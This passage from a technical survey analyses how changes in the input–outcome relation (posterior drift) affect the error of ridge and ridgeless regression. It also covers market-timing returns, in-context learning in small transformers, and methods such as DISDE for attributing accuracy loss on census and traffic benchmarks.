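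The balance between the two terms depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. With σ² = 1 and S = 5, the excess risk for c > 1 falls to about 3.5 at c = 1.8 and then rises towards 5. If S is no larger than σ², the excess risk keeps falling as c grows, but never below S. In both cases, a model with a small c does better than any overparametrised one.

### Adding drift

Coqueret and Laguerre let the coefficients change from β₀ to β₁ after training. The excess risk becomes

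σ²c/(1 − c) + d for c < 1,

σ²/(c − 1) + d/c + (1 − 1/c)‖β₁‖² for c > 1.

The noise terms are the same as before, because they depend only on the training data. Below c = 1, the model estimates the whole of β₀, so the drift adds its full size d to the error. Above c = 1, the projection argument applies separately to the n directions that the training data cover and to the remaining directions. In the covered directions, the model has learned β₀ instead of β₁, and the squared length of the difference there is d/c on average. In the remaining directions, the model's estimate is zero, so it misses that part of β₁, which adds (1 − 1/c)‖β₁‖² to the error.

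The table gives the excess risk for σ² = 1 when β₀ and β₁ both have squared length 1, so drift changes only the vector's direction. The zero forecast, which always predicts zero, has an excess risk of ‖β₁‖².

| Angle between β₀ and β₁ | d | c = 0.5 | c = 2 | c = 10 | Zero forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (no drift) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 60° | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.11 | 1 |
| 90° | 2 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 1.21 | 1 |
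| 180° (all signs reversed) | 4 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 1.41 | 1 |

A complete reversal adds 4 to the excess risk of the model with c = 0.5 and only 0.4 to that of the model with c = 10. The larger model is more robust mainly because it has learned so little that its predictions are close to zero, and it doesn't beat the zero forecast in any row.

Coqueret and Laguerre conclude that their theoretical results "exhaustively and invariably point to a natural degradation of performance" as drift increases. For squared error above c = 1, this is too strong, because it holds only if the length of β₁ stays the same. If c = 2, σ² = 1 and S = 1, halving every coefficient lowers the excess risk from 1.5 to 1.25. The risk falls because a ridgeless model with c > 1, like a ridge model, makes predictions that are too small on average. The model still does worse than a forecast of zero, and the gap widens, because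 the zero forecast's excess risk falls from 1 to 0.25.

### Inputs that the model lacks

Most real models lack some relevant inputs. Let U₀ and U₁ be the squared lengths of the missing inputs' coefficient vector before and after the change. If the missing inputs are independent of the observed ones, Coqueret and Laguerre's full formula replaces σ² in the formula above with σ² + U₀ and adds a term U₁ at the end.

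The missing inputs act as additional noise during training, so U₀ is added to σ². After training, they affect the outcome in ways that no model without them could predict, which adds U₁ to the error of every such model, including the zero forecast. Only the sizes U₀ and U₁ matter here, so changing the sign of every missing coefficient would leave the model's error the same, because the model never used those inputs.

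This changes when the missing inputs are correlated with the observed ones, as savings were with steady jobs in the bank example. A change in that correlation then affects d.

### When does the model beat the zero forecast?

The inner product of β₀ and β₁ is S times the alignment κ cos θ, so d = S + ‖β₁‖² − 2Sκ cos θ. Putting this into the formulas and subtracting ‖β₁‖², the excess risk of the zero forecast, shows that the model wins only if

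S(2κ cos θ − 1) > σ²c/(1 − c) for c < 1,

S(2κ cos θ − 1) > σ²c/(c − 1) for c > 1.

Without drift, the alignment is 1 and the left side equals S. Drift therefore has the same effect in this comparison as a weaker signal. For example, when the coefficients change from (2, 1) to (1, 2), S is 5 and the alignment is 0.8, so the model beats the zero forecast under the same conditions as a drift-free model with a signal of 3.

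With σ² = 1, the alignment must exceed these values:

| Signal strength S | c = 0.5 | c = 2 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 3.00 | 5.50 | 3.28 |

With a strong signal, the model can tolerate a good deal of drift. With S = 0.2, it does worse than the baseline even without drift, and at c = 0.5 it could do better only if the relation became three times as strong after training. Missing inputs increase the required alignment. If the model lacks inputs that carry 2 of the 5 units of signal, the required alignment at c = 0.5 rises from 0.6 to 1, so the model can at best match the baseline unless the relation strengthens.

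No amount of data helps when the alignment is one half or less, because the left side is then zero or negative. Even the exact β₀ would predict no better than the zero forecast, since β₀ is at least as far from β₁ as zero is. This happens, for example, when all coefficients fall by half, or when the coefficient vector turns by 60° and keeps its length.

Without drift and with c below 1, the model beats the zero forecast if c is less than S/(S + σ²), the share of the outcome's variance that the inputs account for. Coqueret and Laguerre note that this share is mostly below 5% for monthly stock returns. At 5%, ridgeless regression needs more than 20 observations per coefficient to beat the zero forecast without drift, and about 33 if the alignment is 0.8. An overparametrised model can't beat it with such a weak signal, because S/σ² would have to exceed c/(c − 1), which is always above 1.

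### Market timing

Investors care more about how a strategy performs than about the squared error of its forecasts. Market timing means changing the size of a position in a market according to a forecast of its return. In the strategy that Coqueret and Laguerre study, the position equals the forecast, so the investor holds twice as much when the forecast is twice as high and bets on a fall when it is negative. The strategy's return each month is the forecast times the market's actual return in excess of the risk-free interest rate.

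They prove that with independent inputs the strategy's expected return approaches

f · S · κ cos θ.

For ridgeless regression, the factor f is 1 below c = 1 and 1/c above it. The projection argument explains this too. Averaged over new inputs, the product of forecast and return equals the inner product of the estimated coefficients and β₁, and above c = 1 the estimate contains only a share 1/c of the coefficients it is meant to recover. A ridge penalty reduces f further.

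Earning a positive expected return is much easier than beating the zero forecast in squared error. Any positive alignment is enough for a positive expected return, but beating the zero forecast takes an alignment above one half, and usually well above it. With S = 0.2, σ² = 1, c = 0.5 and no drift, the model's excess risk is 1, against 0.2 for the zero forecast, yet its expected return is 0.2 because its forecasts, though much too large, point the right way on average. If the alignment is negative, the strategy loses money on average.

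Drift reduces the expected return whenever the alignment is below 1. If β₀ and β₁ have the same length, the reduction is f·d/2. For example, when the coefficients change from (2, 1) to (1, 2), the expected return for c < 1 falls from 5 to 4.

Coqueret and Laguerre checked these results by simulation, with 100 observations and a pool of 300 independent, normally distributed inputs. They set all observed coefficients equal, then multiplied each by a factor between 0.2 and 1 after training. They fitted models with fewer and with more coefficients than observations, and averaged over 100,000 random draws. As the theory predicts, the mean return rose linearly with the alignment. These simulations confirm the algebra, but they cover only drift that weakens the whole relation evenly, and not cases where some inputs become more important and others less.

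### Why does drift hurt the Sharpe ratio of complex models?

The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. Doubling every position doubles both, so the ratio stays the same.

Coqueret and Laguerre calculated how drift affects the Sharpe ratio for 1,000 observations, a pool of 3,000 inputs, almost no penalty, and total signal strengths of 0.2, 2 and 5. At 5, drift does only mild damage. At 2 and 0.2, the Sharpe ratios are lower even without drift, and drift takes away more of them. The weak-signal case is the relevant one for investors, and real signals are weaker still. With σ² = 1, a signal of 0.2 accounts for 17% of the variance of returns, while forecasts of monthly returns rarely account for even 5%.

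They also found that drift does more harm in the overparametrised regime. This seems to contradict the formula for squared error, in which the drift term shrinks as 1/c.

The explanation is that the two measures treat small forecasts differently. The average squared position equals the squared length of the estimated coefficients, which Hastie and colleagues also derived. It is S + σ²c/(1 − c) below c = 1 and S/c + σ²/(c − 1) above. For normally distributed inputs, the variance of the strategy's return is this quantity times (σ² + ‖β₁‖²), plus the square of the expected return. With σ² = 1, S = 5, an alignment of 0.8 and no change in length, the formulas give:

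| c | Squared error added by drift | Sharpe ratio without drift | Sharpe ratio with drift | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 13% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 19% |

Drift adds little to the squared error of a very complex model because its forecasts are small. But the Sharpe ratio does not depend on the scale of the forecasts, so small forecasts do not protect it. Drift cuts the expected return by 20% at every level of complexity, while the positions stay as large as before because they depend only on the training data. At c = 0.5, the Sharpe ratio falls by less than 20% because part of the strategy's risk comes from its own success in forecasting, and drift reduces this part as well. In the complex model, nearly all the risk is noise, so the Sharpe ratio falls by almost the full 20%.

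Coqueret and Laguerre's curves also differ in setup from the 1/c formula, which holds the signal and the drift fixed as c grows. In the curves, the model takes more and more inputs from a fixed pool, and each new input adds some signal and some drift. If both are spread evenly over the pool, d grows in proportion to p, which cancels the 1/c.

With a total signal of 5 and an alignment of 0.8, drift lowers the Sharpe ratio from 0.14 to 0.11 for a model that uses 500 of the 3,000 inputs, and from 0.42 to 0.35 for a model that uses all of them. The complex model loses more mostly because it started with a higher ratio, and it still performs better after the drift. So their finding doesn't support choosing a small model that lacks most of the relevant inputs.

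### Overparametrisation under covariate shift

When only the inputs change, overparametrisation can help. In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) studied ridge regression on random features, which are the outputs of a one-layer neural network whose random weights stay fixed. Adding random features makes the model more complex without adding inputs. They assumed normally distributed inputs and a fixed linear relation between inputs and targets, and considered shifts that make the new inputs vary more in directions where the old ones varied little.

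If the shift leaves the inputs' total variance unchanged and the model is fitted without a regularisation penalty, adding features to an overparametrised model never increases its error on shifted data or widens the gap between that error and the error on unshifted data. The two errors are linearly related across models of different sizes. Under a harmful shift, any reduction in error on unshifted data comes with at least as large a reduction on shifted data.

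This last result shows how posterior drift differs from covariate shift. Under covariate shift, β₀ still describes the relation between inputs and targets, so whatever helps a model estimate β₀ also helps it on the new inputs. Posterior drift changes that relation to β₁, and a more accurate estimate of β₀ may be no closer to β₁.

Even under covariate shift, a more complex model does not always have lower error. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that error fell steadily with complexity when they chose the best penalty for the shifted data. But an analyst can usually choose only the best penalty for the old data, and with that penalty the error still peaked as complexity grew under severe shifts.

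Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, found that the benefit depends on how the inputs vary. Suppose a model is trained on n examples whose inputs have k directions of high variance and many of low variance. Ignoring constants, the error from noise is k/n + n/R, where R is the effective number of low-variance directions. A shift that doubles the high variances and cuts the low ones to a tenth changes this to 2k/n + 0.1n/R. With n = 60 and k = 10, the shift lowers the error of a mildly overparametrised model (R = 90) from 0.83 to 0.40, but raises that of a severely overparametrised one (R = 6,000) from 0.18 to 0.33. In experiments on real images, they found that blur could reduce the error of overparametrised models and that added noise increased it.

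Their decomposition of the error also allows for posterior drift. It contains the squared distance between the old and new coefficients, with each direction weighted by the variance of the new inputs. A changed coefficient therefore does more damage if its input also starts to vary more. For independent inputs, the decomposition agrees with d/c once we include its cross term between the drift and the part of β₀ that the model failed to learn. Without the cross term, the two would again seem to conflict, because the squared-distance term does not shrink with complexity.

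Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, allowed any change in the inputs' variances and correlations. They proved that a model that fits noisy training data perfectly can still predict well after the shift if the new inputs' total variance in the minor directions is not much larger than before. Otherwise, the excess risk of ridge regression can fall as slowly as 1/√n. Regression on the main directions alone keeps the faster 1/n rate if most of the signal lies in those directions.

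### How far do the drift formulas apply?

Ridgeless regression does poorly against the zero forecast, but nobody needs to use it when the signal is weak. Hastie and colleagues show that with independent inputs and no drift, ridge regression with the best penalty has a lower risk than ridgeless regression at every level of complexity, and that cross-validation on the training data finds this penalty. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026) reports that ridge beats ordinary least squares in simulations with 0.6 coefficients per observation, most clearly when the signal is weak. Larger penalties also gave higher Sharpe ratios in Coqueret and Laguerre's simulations.

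Tuning the penalty reduces error from noise better than error from drift. The best penalty without drift is λ = cσ²/S, which depends only on the old relation. With S = 0.2, σ² = 1 and c = 0.5, the penalty is 2.5, enough to pull the forecasts most of the way to zero. With plenty of data, the penalty is close to zero, and the model predicts almost exactly as β₀ would, however far β₁ has moved from it.

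The other strong assumption is that the inputs are independent. Coqueret and Laguerre's most general formula for the strategy's return allows correlated inputs, but they describe it as "impossible to interpret". *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that dependence in the data can produce several peaks in the risk instead of one.

Correlation can also make complexity more useful. If a few hidden factors drive all the inputs and the outcome depends on those factors, each additional input adds a little information about them. Hastie and colleagues found that the risk can then keep falling as c grows. Such a model learns the old relation well even when c is large, so complexity probably protects it less from drift than the 1/c term suggests.

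The formulas describe a limit, and a particular training sample can give a quite different result. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (2026) studies how likely such deviations are. Ridgeless regression is especially prone to these deviations because it divides by the variance of the training inputs in each direction they cover, and some variances can be close to zero. A ridge penalty keeps the divisor away from zero.

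All of these models are linear in their coefficients. Hastie and colleagues proved that some nonlinear random features give the same risk as independent inputs, so the results extend a little further. But those features stay fixed during training. Neural networks usually learn their features, which Hastie and colleagues warn could change the behaviour significantly.

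## When does more training data make predictions worse?

More data from the old relation gives a better estimate of the old coefficients β₀. Whether it also brings the model closer to the new coefficients β₁ depends on how much the relation has changed. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2024) derives the point at which more data stops helping ridge regression and starts to hurt it.

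A badly tuned model can get worse with more data even without drift, as the double-descent peak shows. Patil and colleagues prove that for any fixed penalty there are noise levels at which this happens. To rule out this cause, Nguyen and colleagues used the best penalty for the old relation, λ = cσ²/S. With this penalty and no drift, the risk always falls as the amount of data grows.

### The threshold at one half

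With no data, ridge regression makes the zero forecast, whose excess risk is the squared length of β₁, or κ²S. With unlimited data, it learns β₀ exactly, and its excess risk is the drift size,

d = (1 − 2κ cos θ + κ²)S.

This is smaller than κ²S if the alignment κ cos θ is above one half, and larger if it is below.

The same threshold applies at every sample size in between, provided the inputs are independent and have equal variance. Let r be the share of β₀ that the model has learned on average, which rises from 0 to 1 as the data grows. With the tuned penalty, the average squared length of the estimated coefficients is rS, and their average inner product with β₁ is rSκ cos θ. Expanding the squared distance between the estimate and β₁ gives

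excess risk = κ²S − r(2κ cos θ − 1)S.

Increasing r lowers the risk if the alignment is above one half and raises it if the alignment is below one half. At exactly one half, the amount of data doesn't affect the risk. Noise slows the growth of r but doesn't change whether increasing r raises or lowers the risk, so the threshold is the same at every noise level. A ridgeless model, by contrast, needs a higher alignment to beat the zero forecast when the data is noisy.

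Nguyen and colleagues compare the threshold to a phase transition in physics because the lowest achievable risk has a kink there. In practice, the risk changes little at the threshold. With S = 1 and an alignment of 0.45, even unlimited data raises the excess risk by only 0.1.

### Shrinking, rotating and vanishing coefficients

The table gives the excess risk for S = σ² = 1.

| Change in the relation | Alignment | No data | 0.1 observations per coefficient | 1 | 10 | Unlimited |
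|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0 |
| All coefficients shrink to 80% | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| All coefficients shrink to 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All coefficients shrink to 30% | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotation by 90° | 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.38 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
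| Inputs with 70% of the signal become uninformative | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

If all coefficients shrink by the same factor, more training data makes predictions worse once the coefficients fall below half their old size. The model's direction is still correct, but its predictions are more than twice as large as they should be.

If the coefficient vector rotates but keeps its length, more training data makes predictions worse once the angle exceeds 60 degrees, where the cosine is one half. Reversing the signs of some coefficients rotates the vector in this way. If the reversed coefficients carry a share f of the signal strength, the cosine is 1 − 2f, so more data makes predictions worse once f exceeds a quarter.

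In the last case, some coefficients stay the same and the others drop to zero. The alignment then equals the share of the signal that came from the unchanged coefficients, and more data makes predictions worse when that share is below half. Reversing a coefficient therefore lowers the alignment twice as much as setting it to zero.

### Inputs that differ in variance

When inputs have different variances, more data can help at first and hurt later, or the other way round. Nguyen and colleagues studied a case in which half the inputs have ten times the variance of the other half, and each half accounts for the same part of the outcome's variance. For a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 and a penalty tuned to the old relation, their formula gives these excess risks, in units of the old signal:

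| Observations per coefficient | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 10 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Low-variance inputs become uninformative | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| High-variance inputs become uninformative | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The two kinds of drift start and end at the same risk, but as the training set grows, risk falls and then rises under one kind, and rises and then falls under the other. The curves differ because ridge regression learns the effects of high-variance inputs first. With one observation per coefficient, the model has learned about 44% of the high-variance coefficients and 7% of the low-variance ones. With ten, it has learned 99% and 89%.

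If the low-variance coefficients have become useless, the model learns mostly what is still true from a small sample, and further data adds the obsolete part. If the high-variance coefficients have become useless, the model learns the obsolete part first. In this second case, the risk is near its peak at two observations per coefficient, where the model has learned 88% of the obsolete part and 43% of the part that still holds. More data increases the risk before the peak and reduces it afterwards, so a test limited to small or large samples would give a misleading picture of its effect.

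Song and Ding (2026), in *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity*, find that the ridge penalty also damps the effect of drift in low-variance directions when coefficients drift gradually. This protection weakens as the training data grows, because a penalty tuned to the old relation gets smaller.

### Transformers that learn from examples in their input

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the threshold on a transformer, the kind of neural network used in large language models. A trained transformer can learn a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights, an ability called in-context learning. Earlier research had argued that on linear tasks transformers do roughly what optimally tuned ridge regression does. If so, the number of examples in the input, or context, corresponds to the sample size.

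An eight-layer transformer trained on about a million (2²⁰) linear relations, each with 32 inputs. Each training sequence contained noisy examples from a single relation, and the network learned to predict the next outcome. The tests used 10,000 new relations. All the examples in the context followed coefficients β₀, but the correct answer to the final query followed β₁. The tests covered both shrinking and rotating coefficients, with contexts of up to about 48 examples.

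The transformer's risk closely matched the ridge formula. Longer contexts improved its predictions under weak drift and made them worse under strong drift. However, the context contained no sign of the change, so no method could have adapted to it. The experiment mainly confirms that a small transformer behaves like tuned ridge regression, and the drift threshold above which longer contexts hurt follows from that.

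In a second, more surprising test, the inputs had unequal variances, and only the high-variance coefficients shrank. A transformer trained on equal-variance inputs showed an even higher hill in its risk than the theory predicts for ordinary ridge regression. One trained on unequal-variance inputs behaved as if it penalised each direction in proportion to its variance, which is equivalent to rescaling all directions to the same variance. This rescaling removes the hill. It would also remove the valley, leaving both drift rows of the table above flat at 0.50.

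Analysts often standardise their inputs before fitting a ridge model, which gives every direction the same variance if the inputs are uncorrelated. Correlated inputs still have directions of high and low variance after standardisation, so the prediction error can still rise and fall as training data is added.

### Images with shuffled features

For classification, Nguyen and colleagues used two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing). They fitted multinomial logistic regression, a linear classifier for several classes, to between 10,000 and 60,000 training images. Then they split the test images into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance, and shuffled the low-variance components among the images. Each shuffled component kept its distribution but was no longer related to the label.

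More training data improved accuracy on altered images that kept most of their components intact, but reduced it on images that kept only a few. This fits the theory for low-variance drift, in which large samples make predictions worse because the model learns details that are no longer useful.

The drift in this experiment is artificial and isn't strictly posterior drift. Principal components are uncorrelated but not independent, so mixing components from different images produces combinations that real images rarely contain. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier can get worse with more data, but it doesn't test whether the switch occurs at one half.

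### Do larger models show the same effect?

In the closest later test, *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) also used small transformers. They gave the models up to 20 examples of a linear function followed by up to 20 of a quadratic one, then asked for another value of the quadratic function. More linear examples made the answer worse, while more quadratic examples improved it with diminishing returns. This is a harder test of adaptation than a change at the query, because the context contains evidence of the new relation and the model fails to use it fully. Networks that had trained on the two kinds of function in random order recovered worst. Rød and colleagues caution that their results are not a direct quantitative claim about large language models.

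In large language models, long contexts can reduce accuracy even without drift. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 76% to 73% when the number of examples rose from 256 to 512. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), adding more demonstrations to the prompt first raised accuracy, then lowered it below that of a prompt with none. The paper attributes the decline to the length of the context and distraction from the question. Rød and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model answered every question about a short story correctly when given one story at a time, but only about 75% of them when given eight stories at once.

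These results don't confirm the threshold, since the relation between question and answer never changed. A proper test on a large model would have to compare contexts of equal length with and without drift. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of models that learn to act from examples of past behaviour, notes that after a change, a longer context may supply more evidence of the new conditions but may also contain a larger share of outdated evidence. Theory offers little guidance here because, according to *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026), it mostly rests on the assumption that all examples in the context come from one function.

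### A penalty tuned to the new relation

The threshold applies when the analyst tunes the penalty to the old relation. Patil and colleagues prove that if the analyst instead chooses the best penalty for the new distribution, more old data never increases the risk of ridge regression, however the relation or the inputs have changed. The proof allows negative penalties, which enlarge the predictions instead of shrinking them.

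The two results are compatible because the damage comes from the size of the predictions. Song and Ding split a forecast's R² against the zero forecast into three parts:

R² = 2ag − g² − u.

In this section, a is the cosine between the outcomes and the average forecast over repeated fits, g is the size of that forecast relative to the outcomes, and u measures how much the fits differ from one another. When a is positive, the forecast removes error in proportion to g but also adds error that grows with g². More old data makes ridge forecasts larger, and under strong drift the added error grows faster than the error removed.

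Multiplying the forecasts by the right constant prevents this. In the case with equal variances, the best multiplier is κ cos θ, and the excess risk becomes

κ²S(1 − r cos²θ),

which never rises with r. Suppose all coefficients shrink to 30% and the old data is unlimited. A penalty tuned to the old relation leaves an excess risk of 0.49. A penalty of λ = 7/3 shrinks the predictions to exactly 30% and leaves none.

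But to choose that penalty, an analyst must know how the relation has changed, which requires some outcomes from the new distribution. Patil and colleagues study the best possible penalty and leave open how to find it from data. Without new outcomes, an analyst can tune the penalty only to the old relation, and the threshold applies.

### Adding old data to new data

The threshold also assumes that all the training data comes from one old relation. If the relation drifts continuously, a larger sample usually reaches further into the past, so choosing a training window becomes a separate problem. If some data from the new relation is available, a forecast of zero is no longer the only alternative to using the old data.

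Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, consider n₁ old and n₂ new observations, with n₂ larger than the number of coefficients p. They fit both sets with one shared coefficient vector, which they rescale for each set. For inputs with the same distribution in both sets and randomly drawn changes in the coefficients, they find three ranges of drift size:

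- If d is at most σ²p/(n₂ − p), old data always helps.
- If d is between that value and σ²n₂/(n₂ − p), old data helps only up to a certain amount.
- If d is larger still, any amount of old data hurts.

The first limit is the excess risk of least squares on the new data alone. With 100 coefficients, 300 new observations and σ² = 0.25, the two limits are 0.125 and 0.375. So whether to add old data depends on how much new data there is and how noisy it is, neither of which affects the threshold of one half.

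The same threshold appears when there are fewer new observations than coefficients. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, fit a ridgeless model to old data, then adjust it as little as possible to fit the new data perfectly. For independent inputs of equal variance, the old data can help only if d is smaller than the squared length of β₁, or equivalently if the alignment is above one half. The signal must also be strong enough relative to the noise.

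Even then, there is a best number of old observations. With 1,000 coefficients, σ² = 1, a squared length of 10 for β₁ and d = 4, it is about 590. Drift only partly explains why this number is so low. Without drift it would still be only about 680, because more old observations bring the ridgeless fit closer to the double-descent peak.

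## How much of the accuracy lost in real data comes from a changed relation?

In real data, the inputs and their relation to the outcome often change together. Measuring the effect of posterior drift therefore means dividing the lost accuracy between the two changes. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) proposed a method for this, DISDE, in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. It requires enough outcomes from the new distribution to evaluate the old model, but not enough to fit a new one.

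### Comparing losses on shared inputs

Let R₀(x) be the model's expected loss at input x under the old relation, and R₁(x) its expected loss there under the new one. With a yes/no outcome, these are the model's error rates among cases with inputs x. The difference R₁(x) − R₀(x) is the effect of the changed relation at x, and we must choose which inputs to average it over. Estimating R₀ takes old data and estimating R₁ takes new data, so we can estimate the difference only at inputs that occur in both.

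Cai and colleagues average over a shared distribution S, which favours inputs that are common in both datasets. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of the old and new inputs, the density of S is proportional to

p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is small wherever p or q is small. The increase in risk then splits into three parts:

E_new[R₁] − E_old[R₀] = (E_S[R₀] − E_old[R₀]) + E_S[R₁ − R₀] + (E_new[R₁] − E_S[R₁]).

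The first part is the effect of moving from the old inputs to the shared ones under the old relation. The second is the effect of changing the relation while the inputs stay fixed, and only this part counts as posterior drift. The third is the effect of moving from the shared inputs to the new ones under the new relation.

The method can't sample from S directly, so it reweights the old and new cases. An analyst trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the two datasets are the same size, the classifier's predicted probability of "new" estimates q/(p + q). Each old case is weighted by this probability, and each new case by the probability of "old". Cases that could only have come from one dataset get almost no weight. The weighted average losses on the old and new cases estimate E_S[R₀] and E_S[R₁], respectively.

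Suppose 80% of a bank's applicants are salaried and 20% are self-employed, and its model is wrong about 10% of the salaried applicants and 30% of the self-employed. Later the proportions reverse, and the error rate among the self-employed rises to 50%. Among 100 old applicants, the 80 salaried each get a weight of 0.2 and the 20 self-employed each get a weight of 0.8. Each group then has a total weight of 16, so the shared distribution is half salaried and half self-employed.

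| Inputs | Relation | Error rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 14% | |
| Shared | Old | 20% | 6 points |
| Shared | New | 30% | 10 points |
| New | New | 42% | 12 points |

DISDE attributes 10 of the 28 points to the changed relation and 18 to the changed inputs. This division is partly a convention, because the changed relation would account for only 4 points if its effect were averaged over the old applicants, and 16 if it were averaged over the new ones. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions were not very sensitive to how they defined the shared distribution, but the alternatives they considered all concentrate on inputs that the two datasets have in common.

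*Why did the Model Fail?*, from the same year, treats the changes as players in a cooperative game and credits each with its Shapley value, which is its average effect over every order in which the changes could happen. For the bank, this is the average of 4 and 16, which is also 10. The two methods can give different results on less symmetrical data.

### When the division misleads

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on 2018 census data, using shifts whose causes they knew. In one test, they trained a model on data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, and deliberately left out education. The model's accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a changed relation and 2.1 to changed inputs. When they added education and refitted the model, still using only West Virginia data, its accuracy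 in Maryland rose to 70%.

Education was a hidden variable here, like savings in the earlier loan example. When a hidden variable causes a large middle term, recording it as an input may fix the problem, and this can take much less work than collecting enough new outcomes to train a new model.

In another test, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, and the new data covered the general population. Accuracy fell by 17.4 points, and DISDE attributed 17.2 of them to inputs that were rare or absent in training. It would have given much the same answer if the relation had also changed among older people, because the training data contained no older people to compare them with. When the inputs in the two datasets barely overlap, the middle term describes only a small and perhaps unusual group, and when they don't overlap at all, the division of the accuracy loss is invalid.

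Averaging can also hide drift. A bank might lend to all applicants while their repayment probabilities change from 0.7 for everyone to 1 for half and 0.4 for the rest. Its error rate then falls by 30 points in the first half and rises by 30 in the second, so the middle term is zero. If the probability instead falls from 0.9 to 0.6 for everyone, the middle term is 30 points, and refitting would recover none of them. The middle term measures how much the changed relation raised one model's error rate, which can differ from both the size of the drift and the benefit of retraining.

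### Census and traffic data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied DISDE to WhyShift, their benchmark of five datasets of real records. Three datasets come from the US census and concern income above $50,000, a recent change of address, and public health insurance. The other two concern the severity of road accidents and whether a taxi ride takes over 30 minutes. They trained 22 kinds of model in more than 86,000 configurations. To divide the accuracy loss, they used the best version of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

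They selected seven shifts to illustrate different patterns. The last column of the table shows how well a model's accuracy on the old data predicts its accuracy on the new data, across all configurations.

| Outcome and shift | Accuracy lost | Share due to changed relation | R² of old and new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
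| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift by resampling people of different ages, because they had found few natural shifts in which changed inputs caused most of the accuracy loss.

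In a study of 169 pairs of old and new data, the changed relation was usually the larger cause of lost accuracy. This was true of 80% of pairs according to the paper's introduction, but a later passage attributes over half of the loss to the changed relation in 87.2% of pairs, and over 60% of it in 70.2%. The 169 pairs are described in one place as those in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, and elsewhere as all the pairs in the study's seven settings, including the New York pair, where the drop was 6.4. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, and it may not apply to milder shifts.

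The same group's expanded study, the August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), covers eight datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Changes in P(Y|X) are still the most common kind of shift, but this isn't independent confirmation because the study builds on the original benchmark. Other tabular benchmarks include *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), and later work on language-model embeddings covers 7,650 geographic shifts.

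WhyShift also gives an example from natural data of a hidden variable that explains most of the accuracy lost in one shift but not in another. The income model trained on California data has no input for how well a person speaks English, which matters more in Puerto Rico, where most people speak Spanish. When Liu and colleagues added English proficiency from the census records, the drop in accuracy in Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding it made no significant difference when they moved the model to South Dakota.

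If changed inputs cause most of the loss, the models that did best on the old data also tend to do best on the new data. This fits Tripuraneni and colleagues' result that errors on the old and new data are linearly related under covariate shift. When the relation changes, this link is weaker, so choosing a model by its old accuracy is less reliable. But the share of the loss due to the changed relation doesn't determine how weak the link is. The taxi data have the largest share and an R² of 0.51, while the accident data have a share of 60% and an R² of 0.04.

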